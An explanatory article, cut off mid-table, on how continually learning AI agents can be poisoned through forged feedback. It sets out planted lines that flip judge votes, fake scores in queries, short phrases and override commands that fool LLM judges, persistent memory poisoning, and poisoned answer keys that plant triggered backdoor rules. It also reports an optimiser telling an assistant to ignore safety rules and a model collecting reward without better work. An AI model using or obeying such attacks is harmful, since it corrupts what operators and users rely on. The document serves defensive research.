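# Authenticating the feedback that deployed AI agents learn from

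## How deployed agents turn feedback into learning

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works on a task by taking actions. It reads a request, calls a tool (a search engine, a code editor, a payment system), reads the result and chooses the next step. Most agents stay the same between releases because their developer freezes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, after training. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) points out that an agent that works through a difficult request today therefore has to work it out again from the beginning when the same request comes in tomorrow.

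Some agents keep learning after release. They collect ratings, replies, purchases and test results from ordinary use and change their behaviour in response, in some cases within hours. Developers want this because real users are hard to simulate and ordinary use produces the evidence anyway. But anyone who can supply that evidence can also steer the agent. This may include a customer with a grudge, a competitor with a thousand accounts or the author of a web page the agent reads. A learning system has no built-in way to tell them apart from the people it should serve.

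### Where a lesson ends up

Feedback can change an agent's weights, memory, skills or system prompt. Further training adjusts the weights so that some outputs become more likely and others less. The change reaches every user of that copy of the model, and nobody can simply read it from the weights afterwards. Memory is a store outside the model where the agent keeps notes and looks them up in later tasks. It is easier to inspect than the weights, and a person can open it and delete a bad note. A skill is a reusable written instruction or program that the agent saves from experience and loads when a similar task comes up. Tablan and colleagues list several systems that save skills, among them Voyager, which builds a library of small programs, and AutoSkill, which extracts skills from records of past interactions and keeps successive versions of them. The system prompt is the set of standing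 instructions that an operator places before every conversation. An automatic process can rewrite these instructions, test the result and keep the version that scores best. In all four cases, promotion is the step at which feedback or experience becomes a lasting change.

An agent can learn a good deal through memory alone. Tablan and colleagues, whose employer makes the memory system they tested, gave a customer-service agent 97 simulated banking tasks, with four attempts at each, and did not change the model's weights. After each attempt, the agent received feedback and wrote a rule of the form "when this happens, do that" into a searchable store. A comparison agent could search the bank's policy documents but kept nothing between attempts. When the feedback was only a verdict of right or wrong, the learning agent's success rate was 1.6 times the comparison agent's. When the learning agent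 also received the verified sequence of actions after each failure, its success rate was 2.6 times as high, and it solved 22 of the 84 tasks that the comparison agent had never solved. The rules also helped models that had not written them. Mistral Large did better with rules written by Claude Sonnet 5, and Claude Sonnet 5 improved by a smaller margin with Mistral Large's rules.

The evaluator in that experiment always gave correct feedback, so the gains are evidence of what good feedback can do. A false rule in a shared store would presumably spread between agents as easily as a correct one.

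### What counts as feedback, and who can write it

The simplest kind of feedback is explicit, such as a thumbs-up, a star score or a written complaint. Developers also read implicit signs from what people do, for example whether a programmer keeps the agent's edit or a shopper buys the product.

Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents*, trained a shopping agent on logs of such behaviour. For sessions that ended in a purchase, the reward depended on where the agent had ranked the item the customer bought: 1 for first place, 0.5 for third, and 0 for anything below tenth. Purchases are rare and come late, and it is hard to tell which of the agent's remarks led to one. So the researchers also had a language model sort customers' follow-up messages into five types. In the first four, the customer points out that the agent broke a stated requirement,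 adds a constraint the agent could have inferred, rejects the suggestion without giving a reason, or compares products in a way that reveals a preference. In the fifth, the customer changes the subject or abandons the search. The researchers discarded this type because it carries little information about the quality of the recommendation. They call the conversational feedback sparse and noisy, and the language model can also misclassify messages.

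A next-state signal is whatever follows an agent's action, such as a user's reply or a tool's output, when a system uses it as evidence of success or failure. These signals overlap with implicit signs, but they can come from machines as well as people. Error messages and passing software tests both count.

Other feedback comes from tests prepared in advance. A reference answer is a stored correct answer that a program uses to score the agent's output, such as the correct final state of the bank's database in Tablan and colleagues' tasks. A fitness score is the number an evolutionary or search process uses to keep or discard versions of an agent. It may summarise hundreds of individual results, and an error in the scoring program affects every version being compared.

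Each kind has a different set of possible authors.

| Kind of feedback | Who can write to it |
|---|---|
| Explicit rating | Anyone with an account, and any program that acts through that account |
| Implicit sign | The user, by ordinary behaviour; the software that observes and reports the behaviour |
| Next-state signal | The user; whoever controls the tool, file or website that the agent touched |
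| Reference answer | The people or programs that compile and maintain the answers |
| Fitness score | The author and operator of the test; sometimes the agent itself, if it can reach the scoring program |

### Cursor: a new model every five hours

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in agent. SpaceX completed its purchase of the company in August 2026 (Cursor, 2026), and the product became Grok Build on 30 November (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*). Before the sale, Cursor's engineers described two systems that learn from users in near real time.

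The earlier one trains Tab, a model that suggests the programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain its reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user will accept with probability *p*, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*), which equals *p* − 0.25. A model that maximises this reward will show a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance exceeds 25%. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's length, among other things. The model trained on it made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher.

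The later system trains Composer, the model behind Cursor's agent. Composer first goes through conventional training. The Cursor Research Team (2026), in *Composer 2 Technical Report*, describe continued pretraining on data, followed by large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Much of that practice takes place in simulated coding environments. A simulation can reproduce a computer quite faithfully, but it is much worse at reproducing the person giving the orders, and Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, give this as the reason for learning from live use. Their cycle runs as follows:

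1. Cursor serves the current version of the model, called a checkpoint, to users. Software in the editor turns what they do into signals.
2. Cursor's servers collect billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from these interactions and distil them into rewards. Part of the reward depends on the edits that the model makes.
3. The training program works out how to adjust all the weights in the light of those rewards, and applies the change.
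4. The new checkpoint goes through a set of evaluations, including the company's own benchmark, CursorBench, to catch any significant loss of performance.
5. If the results are good, Cursor deploys the checkpoint, and users' reactions to it feed the next round.

The whole cycle takes about five hours. Speed matters because the method works best when the data comes from the same model that is being trained. Reactions to an older model are a poorer guide to improving the current one. In an A/B test, which gives different users different versions and compares the outcomes, the method modestly improved Composer 1.5. The agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

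As a defence against bad feedback, this loop has the advantage of size. One user contributes a tiny part of each batch, and an individual's odd behaviour should mostly wash out. Many accounts acting together would not wash out so easily. The evaluations in step 4 offer some protection, though a checkpoint can pass them and still have acquired a habit that none of them tests for. Jackson and colleagues describe no step that checks who produced the interactions. (Composer also found ways to collect reward without doing better work, which is a separate problem from forged feedback.)

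### OpenClaw-RL: a judge reads what happens next

OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that people install on their own computers. In *OpenClaw-RL*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a system that trains the assistant's model while people use it. The model runs on a central server. The assistant sends the server a request, receives an action, carries it out, and includes the outcome in its next request. The server treats that outcome, either a user's reply or a tool's output, as the next-state signal for the earlier action.

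A judge model, which is a language model that turns text or behaviour into a score for learning, scores each action. It reads the action together with what followed. If the task seems to have moved forward, because the user says thanks or a tool returns a clean result, the judge votes +1. If the user asks for a correction or repeats the request, or an error comes back, it votes −1. Ambiguous cases get 0. For example, if the agent renames the wrong file and the user writes "no, I meant the other one", the judge votes −1, even though the user gave no explicit rating. The server can put the same case to the judge several times and use the majority vote as the reward. In experiments with general-purpose agents, Wang and colleagues took three votes for agents that operate graphical interfaces and one for the rest, so a single vote set the reward for most of these agents.

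The user's reply may also contain a correction, which a single number cannot express. When the judge finds one, it writes a short hint, such as "check which file the user has open before renaming". The server adds the hint to the original request and computes which words the same model would now favour at each point of its earlier answer. Training then moves the model towards those words, so that next time it behaves as if it had already received the hint. For each token, the quantity that training minimises is a sum of two terms:

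loss = *w*₁ × (vote term) + *w*₂ × (hint term)

Wang and colleagues set both weights to 1. The vote term comes from a method that normally compares several answers to the same request. A live conversation yields only one answer, so the vote itself determines whether this term makes the whole answer more likely (+1) or less likely (−1). A vote of 0 without a hint produces no training sample.

Hints can destabilise training if they pull the model far from anything it would have written. The system therefore generates up to three candidate hints and picks the one that least changes the model's set of most likely words. It also limits how much a hint can change the probability of any single word, to a factor of about 2.7 in these experiments. Both measures improved stability, but neither tests whether the hint is true.

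To measure how quickly the method works, Wang and colleagues had a language model play three users: a student who wanted homework answers that did not look machine-written, a teaching assistant who wanted detailed grading, and a teacher who wanted friendly comments. None of them stated the preference in the opening message. The researchers counted the sessions it took before the agent's first response suited the user three times in a row. The average was 10.3 sessions when all three users trained one shared model and 15.0 when each trained a separate model. Training began after every 16 samples, so a single reply could make up a sixteenth of an update, a far larger share than any one Cursor user has. The simulated users were all cooperative, so the figures don't show how the system would fare with hostile ones.

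### Poisoning, prompt injection and backdoors

Wang and colleagues themselves warn that misleading corrections or malicious instructions may poison a model that learns from them directly. Poisoning means supplying data or feedback to make a learning system acquire behaviour its operator does not want. Prompt injection means placing text where an agent will read it, such as a web page, an email or a tool's output, so that the model follows it as an instruction even though its author has no authority over the agent. On its own, an injection affects the model only while the text is in its context. But if the agent saves the text as a memory, or a judge model mistakes it for a sign of user satisfaction, the injection becomes a means of poisoning.

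Poisoning can create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a rare phrase. Evaluations like those in Cursor's fourth step will usually miss the backdoor unless they happen to contain the trigger.

### Five questions about one piece of feedback

Plenty of bad feedback involves no attack, and an authentic message can still teach the wrong thing. An invented case helps to separate the ways in which feedback goes wrong. A shop that sells camping equipment runs an agent that answers customers' questions. Any customer may rate the replies they receive, but only the returns team may change what the agent tells everyone about the shop's policies. The system stores each judgement as a feedback record, an item that holds who judged which output, when, through which channel and with what verdict. The rater, meaning the person, program or model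 that supplies the judgement, is a customer in this one:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rater | Customer account 7731, member of the shop's loyalty scheme |
| Request | How long do I have to return an unused tent? |
| Output judged | Conversation 9056, reply 3: "You can return it within 30 days." |
| Channel | Rating button and comment box in the web chat |
| Time | 14 October 2026, 10:42 |
| Verdict | Thumbs down, with the comment "Members get 60 days" |

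Members do get 60 days, and the customer is right to complain. Now let one thing go wrong at a time.

Origin is who or what produced the feedback. Suppose the shop's own checking program, which is also allowed to rate replies, pressed the button during a test while logged in as this customer. The comment is true and the program was allowed to make it, but the record wrongly lists the customer as the source. If the program also files its verdict under its own name, the shop will count one complaint as two independent ones.

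Feedback has integrity if nobody and nothing has altered, replayed or dropped it since the rater gave it. For example, a customer might press the feedback button once, but a network fault sends the record twenty times. Every copy is accurate, but training counts her opinion twenty times.

Standing is a feedback supplier's entitlement to shape the agent's behaviour, for one user or for all. The customer may be genuine and correct but still lack it. If the system turns her comment into a rule for every member, the agent has let someone without standing set company policy, and it will do the same when another customer is wrong.

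Suppose instead that the returns team approves the comment and enters it as a correction, but the agent drops the words "for members" and saves the lesson "returns are open for 60 days". This is a failure of scope (the output, request and circumstances to which a judgement applies). The record of the correction is intact and the team was authorised to make it, but the agent now promises 60 days to customers who have 30.

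Authentic feedback can still be insincere or wrong. If the shop had cut the members' return period to 30 days on 1 October, the customer might remember the old terms and complain in good faith, or she might know the new terms and hope to return the tent late. In both cases her verdict is wrong, even though her identity is genuine, the stored record is intact, she has the right to rate the reply, and her rating is attached to the reply she meant. A cryptographic signature can tie a message to the holder of a secret key and reveal later changes, so it would still verify on this record. Only a check against the returns policy would show that the verdict is wrong.

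OpenClaw-RL addresses part of this problem. Each client connects with a confidential key, so the server can identify the installation, and a session identifier links each reaction to its conversation. The judge also receives an origin label, "user" or "tool", which software outside the model sets to record the channel through which the text arrived. The label identifies only the channel, and the text may have a different author. A tool's output can contain a web page that a stranger wrote, and another program on the user's machine can type into the user's channel. Wang and colleagues also set no rule for who has standing to change the model's behavior. In their joint experiment, the student, the teaching assistant and the teacher all trained the same weights, so one person's preferences about comments could affect another's homework.

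## Feedback forged in the text an agent reads

Someone who writes a web page can supply feedback to an agent without an account with its operator or access to a rating button. This happens if the agent opens the page and a learning system treats the contents as evidence of how well the agent did. Anyone who emails the user, posts a product review or edits a shared document can supply feedback in the same way.

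Attackers can forge feedback in the text an agent reads because a language model receives the operator's instructions, the user's messages, tool results and its own earlier output as a single sequence of text. Role tags divide the sequence into parts, and developers train models to treat the parts differently. For example, a model may take orders from the user but should treat tool output only as information. Judge models and the programs that write an agent's memories work on the same kind of sequence. When a page contains a sentence of praise, an invented score or a passage laid out like a new message from the user, the model has only the tags and the wording to judge whether the feedback is genuine.

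Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that a text's wording has more effect than its tag on which role a model assigns it. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to recognise role tags from a model's internal activity, using identical passages in different tags so that the probe could learn only the effect of the tag. They then took 200 real conversations, put the users' messages inside tool tags and ran the conversations through four open models. The probes still gave a probability of 76–88% that the text was the user's and at most 20% that it was tool output.

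Simply claiming that the user wrote the text also worked. Ye and colleagues hid the same command in web pages with 212 different framings, and the framings that named the user as the author produced the most user-like readings. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent upload a private file, the attack succeeded 2% of the time where the reading was lowest and 70% where it was highest. The study tested commands, not ratings, but the same confusion would presumably help a forged rating written in a user's style.

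### Three votes and one planted line

The judge that Wang and colleagues built for OpenClaw-RL scores an action by what follows it, and it is exposed to forged feedback. Its prompt contains the assistant's output and then the next state, with the origin label printed just above the text, so the label is only more text in the same sequence. The instructions also tell the judge to score a successful, error-free tool result positively, which gives a page that loads properly an advantage whatever it contains.

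Suppose a user wants a four-person tent. The assistant says it has found one and opens a seller's page, but the tent there sleeps two. The page text becomes the next state, and the system asks the judge for three votes. The judge catches the mismatch in two votes and follows the rule about error-free results in the third.

The seller now adds a sentence that reads like a shopper thanking the assistant for finding the right tent. The label above the text is still "tool". Two of the votes count the sentence as confirmation, and one still detects the mismatch.

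| Next state | Votes | Majority | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page without the planted line | −1, −1, +1 | −1 | −1/3 |
| Page with the planted line | +1, +1, −1 | +1 | +1/3 |

In live use, OpenClaw-RL takes the majority vote directly as the advantage, *A*, which is the number that sets the direction and strength of the update. For each token in the assistant's action, the vote term changes the weights in proportion to

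*A* × (the gradient of the token's log-probability)

The planted line reverses the sign of *A*, and therefore the direction of the update. A clipping rule removes the incentive to move a token's probability further once it has fallen by 20% or risen by 28%. If a token's probability was 0.50, the unaltered page would push it down towards 0.40, while the altered page would push it up towards 0.64.

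The update reinforces the assistant's decision to open this seller's page and its claim that the tent was suitable. The model does not learn to repeat the planted sentence, because that sentence belongs to the next state and not to the assistant's own words. Someone who later examined the model's answers would not find the sentence, only a slightly stronger tendency to choose this seller. Each further visit to the page gives the sentence another chance to trigger a reward.

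Taking several votes gives little protection here, since every voter reads the same planted line. Suppose the line raises the chance of a +1 from one third to two thirds on each vote. The chance that at least two of three votes are +1 then rises from 26% to 74%, a larger increase than for a single vote. Voting can amplify a mistake that all the voters share, even though it reduces random ones. For general-purpose agents, Wang and colleagues add the average vote to a separate reward for the outcome, such as whether software tests passed. There, the planted line would move the total by two thirds of a point instead of two points, and it couldn't change the outcome reward.

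An attacker could also influence the hint, because the judge writes it from the same next state. For example, a page could include a "correction" that recommends its own product. In one version of the system, for agents that solve mathematics problems with tools, the instructions forbid hints that copy or paraphrase the tool's output. This rule was meant to avoid leaking answers, but it would also keep out much of an attacker's wording. The personal assistant's instructions have no such rule.

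### A false preference in memory

A program that writes memories can make the same mistake without any training. It might read an email that misstates the user's wishes and save the misstatement as a preference. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) tested how long such text survives. They appended a malicious instruction to one tool result, let the agent finish that session and then gave it ordinary tasks with no further interference. They did this with five memory systems and 93 sequences of tasks, each within a single area of work such as banking or travel.

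Four of the systems stored some form of the instruction in at least about 98% of runs. The fifth, Mem0, did so in 61%, possibly because it extracts individual facts and drops the rest. The agent did not always act on a stored instruction. It carried out the attacker's aim in at least one later session in 15% of runs with Mem0 and 46% with A-MEM, the most susceptible system. When Yang and colleagues refined the wording for each memory system, the range rose to 30–71%.

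When an agent acted on the planted text, it also recorded what it had done, which created new memories with the same content. Deleting the original entry would not have removed them. With the refined wording, 63% of the later A-MEM sessions that retrieved poisoned text retrieved at least one of these new memories.

### Forged scores in prompt optimisation

The clearest measurements of forged feedback come from prompt optimisers, programs in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a system prompt to improve its score. In *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*, Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) considered an attacker who cannot change the model's weights or the optimiser's code but may be able to submit queries. Submitting queries is easy if the operator optimises on customer traffic and cannot inspect it for privacy reasons. A stronger attacker also controls the scores, perhaps by breaking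 into an outside scoring service.

The optimiser started from a one-line prompt asking for a helpful assistant and ran for 50 steps. At each step, the assistant answered ten queries from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. A reward model scored the answers, and the optimiser used the scores to revise the prompt. The researchers then measured how often the assistant complied with 300 other harmful requests. They report the highest compliance rate at any step minus the rate at the start, because an operator might stop at any point. GPT-4.1 served as both assistant and optimiser except where the table names another model.

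| Experiment | Compliance at start | Highest compliance | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful queries, genuine helpfulness score | 7% | 5% | −2 |
| Harmful queries, different helpfulness model | 8% | 24% | +16 |
| Harmful queries, correctness score | 8% | 27% | +18 |
| Attacker replaces the score with a measure of harm | 7% | 54% | +48 |
| Same, with a different optimiser (Trace) | 8% | 53% | +45 |
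| Same, with GPT-5.1 | 1% | 24% | +24 |
| Fake reward in the queries | 7% | 30% | +23 |
| Fake reward, correctness score | 8% | 56% | +48 |
| Fake reward, 10% harmful queries | 8% | 18% | +10 |
| Fake reward, with highlighting | 7% | 15% | +7 |

(Some changes differ by a point from the other columns because of rounding.)

Harmful queries alone did no damage under the default score. After the first batch, the optimiser added instructions to refuse such requests, although its only stated goal was helpfulness. Zhao and colleagues suspected that the helpfulness score also rewarded harmlessness, and the next two rows support this. Under measures that separate the two more strictly, the assistant became less safe even without forged feedback. Replacing the score did far more damage. The optimiser still had instructions to maximise helpfulness, but it followed the replacement scores and eventually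 told the assistant to ignore its safety rules.

The fake-reward attack needs no access to the scores. The attacker adds text to each query that imitates the field where the optimiser expects feedback. Requests likely to draw a harmful answer carry a fake score of 10, and the others carry a fake score of 0. An attacker can find out which requests draw harmful answers by trying them on the public service. The optimiser reads the genuine scores in the same batch as the fakes and confuses the two. Access to the query channel alone caused about half as much damage as controlling the scores outright, and equal damage with the correctness score.

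The attack also worked when nine out of ten queries came from a mostly harmless collection, a mix closer to ordinary traffic. But it lowered the average genuine score from 0.61 to 0.57, and an operator might notice the drop. Zhao and colleagues ran each experiment once, so differences of a few points mean little, but the gap between −2 and +23 is hard to attribute to chance.

Their defence, called highlighting, encloses every query in a pair of delimiters to show the optimiser where the query ends and the feedback begins. It cut the rise from 23 points to 7, added only a few tokens and brought the average score back to 0.61. The defence assumes that an attacker cannot interfere with the formatting. The software would therefore also have to neutralise any closing delimiter inside the query, or the attacker could end the query early and write in the space reserved for feedback.

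### How easily judge models give way

Other researchers have attacked judge models directly. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input Sequence* (2026) reports four kinds of injection against five judges on four tasks. An attack that searches automatically for effective wording was the most successful against four of the judges, changing up to 73.8% of verdicts. On the fifth, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a plain command to ignore the instructions changed 60.1% of verdicts, compared with 58.2% for the automatic search. Attacks written for one open model worked on a different one 50.5–62.6% of the time, so an attacker does not need to know which judge the operator uses.

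Raina and colleagues found phrases as short as four words that won top marks from LLM judges for any text containing them. They found the phrases using a small model, and the phrases also worked on larger ones, including GPT-3.5. A survey, *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), gives success rates of 89–99% for this attack. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) found that robustness also varied substantially with the judge's prompt template, and the survey puts the largest difference at 40 percentage points.

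Many of these judges are small or old, and a current frontier model would probably do better. But operators have a reason to use small judges, because a judge has to score every interaction. Wang and colleagues used a four-billion-parameter model to judge their personal assistant.

A judge can also go wrong without any injected command. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) rewrote web agents' written reasoning and left their actions and observations unchanged. Over 800 task records, this raised the rate at which judges passed failed work by up to 90%. Inventing signs of progress worked better than changing the style. Better prompts and more computing time for the judge helped but did not solve the problem. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that GPT-4o accepted answers consisting only of punctuation up to 35% of the time, while the researchers' own reward models almost never did. Special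 training can evidently close such a gap once it is known, but it is less clear that it would stop an attacker who keeps changing the wording.

### Keeping the channels apart

An operator's software can label each item with its origin, instead of relying on a model to infer who wrote the text. This is possible because the software handles button presses, chat messages and web pages with different pieces of code. It can store the label outside the text, where nothing on a web page can alter it. In OpenClaw-RL, the judge reads the label but may disregard it. A stricter design uses ordinary code to read the label and decide whether the item can produce a reward.

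Under such a rule, rewards come only from events that the interface recorded as the user's, such as a press of the rating button or a message from a logged-in session. The tent seller's page arrives as tool output, so it earns no votes, whatever its wording. However, the agent also learns nothing from tool results, which provide much of the evidence in many tasks (the section on promotion gives a measurement of this loss). An operator could make exceptions for narrow machine signals, such as the number a program returns to report success or failure. Prose on a web page cannot change that number, though whoever controls the program can.

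The rule is incomplete if the judge still has to interpret what the user typed. Interpreting "yes, that one" requires the assistant's previous answer, which may quote or summarise the seller's page. The planted praise would then reach the judge inside the assistant's own output, so the label has to stay with the text even when the assistant quotes or summarises it.

### Labels on summaries and derived text

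Information-flow control is an old technique in computer security for doing this. Each item carries a label, and software works out the label of anything made from it. In the simplest case there are two levels, trusted and untrusted, and a result is only as trustworthy as its worst input:

trust(result) = min(trust(input 1), …, trust(input *n*))

A summary of a user's message and a stranger's email is therefore untrusted. (Security researchers call this level "integrity", a broader sense of the word than the one defined earlier.)

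*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) distinguishes explicit propagation, in which fragments of the source appear in the result, from implicit propagation, in which the source controls a decision but none of its text appears in the result. A judge's vote is an example of implicit propagation. The +1 for the tent page contains nothing from the page, so a filter that searched rewards for suspicious wording would find nothing. Under information-flow control, the vote inherits the label of everything the judge read and counts as untrusted.

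*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) applies the idea to agents that keep information between requests. In the paper's example, a user asks on Monday for an invoice that contains a criminal's account number, and on Tuesday tells the agent to pay it. SPA writes a complete plan before any tool runs and checks the plan against the labels. It stores the invoice with its untrusted label, and Tuesday's planner receives only a description of the store's contents. When the plan retrieves the invoice, the label comes with it, and SPA rejects the payment if the payment tool requires trusted input. A separate model without access to tools may summarise the invoice, but the summary keeps the label.

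On AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks with attacks, this reduced the success rate of a strong injection attack to 0.0%, and on a version with several linked requests to 0.2%. But the label checks also cut the share of tasks the agent completed when it was not under attack, from 53.0% to 29.0% on the standard set and from 62.5% to 35.3% on the linked one. Many legitimate jobs depend on outside information. For example, a user may want to pay the account printed on an invoice.

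Girrens and Wang designed SPA to guard actions. An operator could extend it to learning by treating the training queue and the memory store as destinations that accept only trusted input. Rejecting an item might do less harm there, since the agent loses one lesson but the user still gets the task done. Nobody has measured this in the studies described here.

The losses come partly from how crudely labels pass through a language model. The model mixes all its input, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls label propagation through it an open problem. For now, the safe assumption is that an output carries the labels of everything in the input. FIDES, the system in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), follows this rule, though its designers concede that it may be too conservative. Once an agent reads one untrusted page, everything it writes afterward in that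 conversation is labeled untrusted, including answers to questions unrelated to the page.

*Sightline* (2026) tries to keep only the labels of inputs that influenced a tool call, but it estimates that influence, so it gives up the guarantee that comes with keeping every label. It removed significantly more of the unnecessary labels than six of seven other methods, and when combined with a rule like that of FIDES, it let none of 34 attack calls through. That is encouraging, but with so few calls, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as about 8%.

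### PIPES: what may this source tell the agent?

Labels that record only "trusted" or "untrusted" are a coarse guide when the agent needs outside information. In *PIPES*, Kariyappa, Klingler and Suh (2026) ask more narrowly whether each part of a tool result is the kind of thing its author is in a position to tell the agent.

Suppose a user wants noodles from the highest-rated restaurant. The delivery platform supplies the ratings, and each restaurant writes its own tags, such as "spicy". A restaurant rated 3.9 writes in its tags that its rating is now 4.9. A filter that looks for commands may miss this because it isn't a command. PIPES checks the tag against a prior, which is an expectation of what the field should contain, and against provenance, which is the record of who controls the field. The tag fails the first check because tags should describe food, and the second because a restaurant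 may not overrule the platform on ratings.

For structured results like this one, developers write down the expectations in advance. For emails and web pages, which may contain almost anything, PIPES infers the expectations from what the agent was doing. If the agent opened the inbox to find a login code from GitHub, it should find a code sent by GitHub. A language model checks the result against these expectations before the agent sees it, and in the experiments the software deleted every part that failed.

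The attacker in these tests had ten attempts per case and could read the reasoning of both the agent and the defence after each failure. Averaged over six groups of tasks, PIPES reduced the attacker's success rate from 84.7% to 2.3% with Gemma 4 31B as the agent, and from 21.6% to 1.1% with GPT-5.6 Luna. The agents' average performance on ordinary tasks was slightly higher with PIPES than without it, at 92.5% against 90.6% for Gemma and 86.5% against 84.0% for Luna. On the structured tasks with Gemma, the attacker's success rate was 2.8% with PIPES, compared with 19.1% and 17.9% with two rival defences, PromptArmor and DRIFT.

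PIPES needs an extra model call for every tool result it assesses, and somebody has to describe the fields of each tool. It also doesn't check facts. Kariyappa and colleagues point out that a false value may pass if it comes from the expected source, fits the field and contradicts nothing more authoritative. They did not test forged feedback, but the same limit would apply to it. A shopper's thanks to the assistant would look out of place in a tent's technical description, but a fake review in the reviews section would look normal.

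### When the user pastes the text

All of these methods have trouble with text that an outsider wrote and the user passes on. Suppose a customer of the camping shop finds a forum post about tent returns, pastes it into the chat and asks whether it is right. The post contains a line praising the shop agent's last answer. The interface records a message from a logged-in customer, and the software correctly labels it "user". If a judge then reads the praise as the customer's own, the forged verdict comes through the only channel from which the system accepts rewards.

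Girrens and Wang treat the user's request as trusted and exclude attacks made through it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) makes the same assumption and notes that earlier agents with information-flow control, including FIDES, did too. The assumption is reasonable for protecting actions, since a system that distrusted its user could hardly do anything. But it leaves a gap when the agent learns from the request, because the user may not have written the text they sent or even read it to the end.

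A chat box can make forged feedback easier to detect by labeling the part of a message that the user pasted. This would miss text that the user retyped, and it would wrongly discount a complaint that the user had drafted in another program. Basing the reward only on the rating button avoids the problem, because pasted text cannot change the rating, but the agent then learns nothing from what its users write.

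## Poisoned answer keys and shared experience

Some of an agent's feedback comes from sources other than its own users and the pages it reads. An operator may tune an agent on a public collection of questions with reference answers, or pool records of other agents' runs and have a language model extract lessons from them. Unlike the tent seller, the people who contribute this material don't have to disguise it as someone else's words, because the operator wants their contributions and the origin label on them is correct.

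### How SkillOpt writes a skill

SkillOpt is a program that improves one written skill and leaves the model's weights alone. Yang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *SkillOpt*, report that it raised GPT-5.5's average accuracy on six benchmarks by 23.5 points, so operators have good reason to use something like it. It needs a training set of tasks, which supplies experience, and a separate validation set, which decides what to keep. Each step runs as follows:

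1. The agent attempts a batch of training tasks with the current skill, and a program scores each attempt against the reference answer.
2. A second model, the analyst, reads successes and failures in small groups and proposes edits that add, delete or replace a rule.
3. The program merges overlapping proposals, ranks them by expected usefulness and keeps only as many as an edit budget allows.
4. It applies the surviving edits together, which produces a candidate skill.
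5. The agent attempts the validation tasks with the candidate. The candidate replaces the current skill only if it scores higher.

After each full pass through the training set, SkillOpt also writes longer-term guidance into a block that the edits in step 2 cannot change. The agent then reads the finished skill before every later task.

Reference answers are used twice in this process. In step 1 they determine which attempts count as failures, and therefore what the analyst tries to fix. In step 5 they determine which candidate wins. In *When Feedback Becomes a Backdoor*, Koh, Lee and colleagues (2026) call an attack through either route "reference-feedback poisoning". In their threat model, the attacker can contribute tasks and answers but cannot change the model, the optimiser, the scoring program or the skill file.

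### A planted rule in a question-answering skill

The first test used SearchQA, a collection of trivia questions that come with snippets from a search engine. The attacker put a made-up tag in front of a question and replaced the reference answer with a fixed two-word phrase. One question asked whom a magazine had called the king of the techno-thriller, and the poisoned key marked the correct answer, "Tom Clancy", wrong. After many such failures, all with the same tag and the same expected phrase, the analyst reasonably concluded from the evidence it had that questions with that tag should be answered with that phrase, and wrote this as a rule.

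Koh and colleagues poisoned 120 of 400 training answers (30%) and left the 100 validation questions and 200 test questions clean. GPT-5.6 Luna served as both agent and analyst. In all three runs, the final skill contained the rule. With each skill, the agent produced the planted phrase on all 200 test questions when they had the tag and on none when they didn't. When the researchers deleted the rule from one skill, the agent stopped producing the phrase on tagged questions, and its accuracy on clean questions stayed at 174 out of 200.

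An operator who checked only accuracy would have noticed very little. In the one run with a matching unpoisoned comparison, the agent answered 169 of 200 clean questions correctly with the poisoned skill and 171 with the unpoisoned one. In two of the three runs, the rule also ended up in the protected block, where later edits could not change it.

One of the rules responded almost only to the exact tag used in training. Another also responded to unseen tags with the same prefix, 200 times out of 200, so an attacker may end up with a backdoor that responds to more tags than the poisoned examples contained.

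The amount of poison the attack needs is hard to determine. In a series of single runs, the rule reached the best skill whenever at least 20% of the training answers were false. Below that, the results were inconsistent. At 10%, the attack succeeded with 5 false answers among 50 but failed with 20 among 200.

### What the validation set rewards

If the attacker can also poison validation answers, the planted rule earns points directly. Let *v* be the share of validation answers that are poisoned, *c*₀ the current skill's accuracy on the clean ones and *c* the candidate's. A current skill without the rule scores (1 − *v*)*c*₀. A candidate that always follows the rule scores (1 − *v*)*c* + *v*. The candidate therefore wins if

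*c*₀ − *c* < *v* / (1 − *v*)

With 10% of validation answers poisoned, the candidate can be up to 11 points worse on genuine questions and still replace the current skill.

Koh and colleagues tested four levels of validation poisoning, running each once with a smaller training set in which 10 of 100 answers were false. With a clean validation set, the rule appeared in several candidates, but none of them won. With 5, 10 or 20 poisoned validation answers out of 100, SkillOpt adopted the rule and kept it. In the run with 10, the winning candidate scored 77, compared with 70 for the previous skill. It matched the answer key on all 10 poisoned items and 67 of the 90 clean ones. The previous skill probably earned all 70 of its points on clean items, in which case the winner was slightly worse at the real task.

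But the three main runs used a clean validation set, and the rule still got through. No validation question carried the tag, so the rule's firing could not change the score. The rule got in because SkillOpt accepts or rejects all of a candidate's edits together. Koh and colleagues demonstrated this using one useful edit from the optimiser and a version of the planted rule without any wording that might affect ordinary answers. They scored each combination ten times on 40 clean questions.

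| Skill | Average score | Times it passed validation |
|---|---|---|
| Initial skill | 0.1700 | 3 of 10 |
| With the planted rule | 0.1700 | 3 of 10 |
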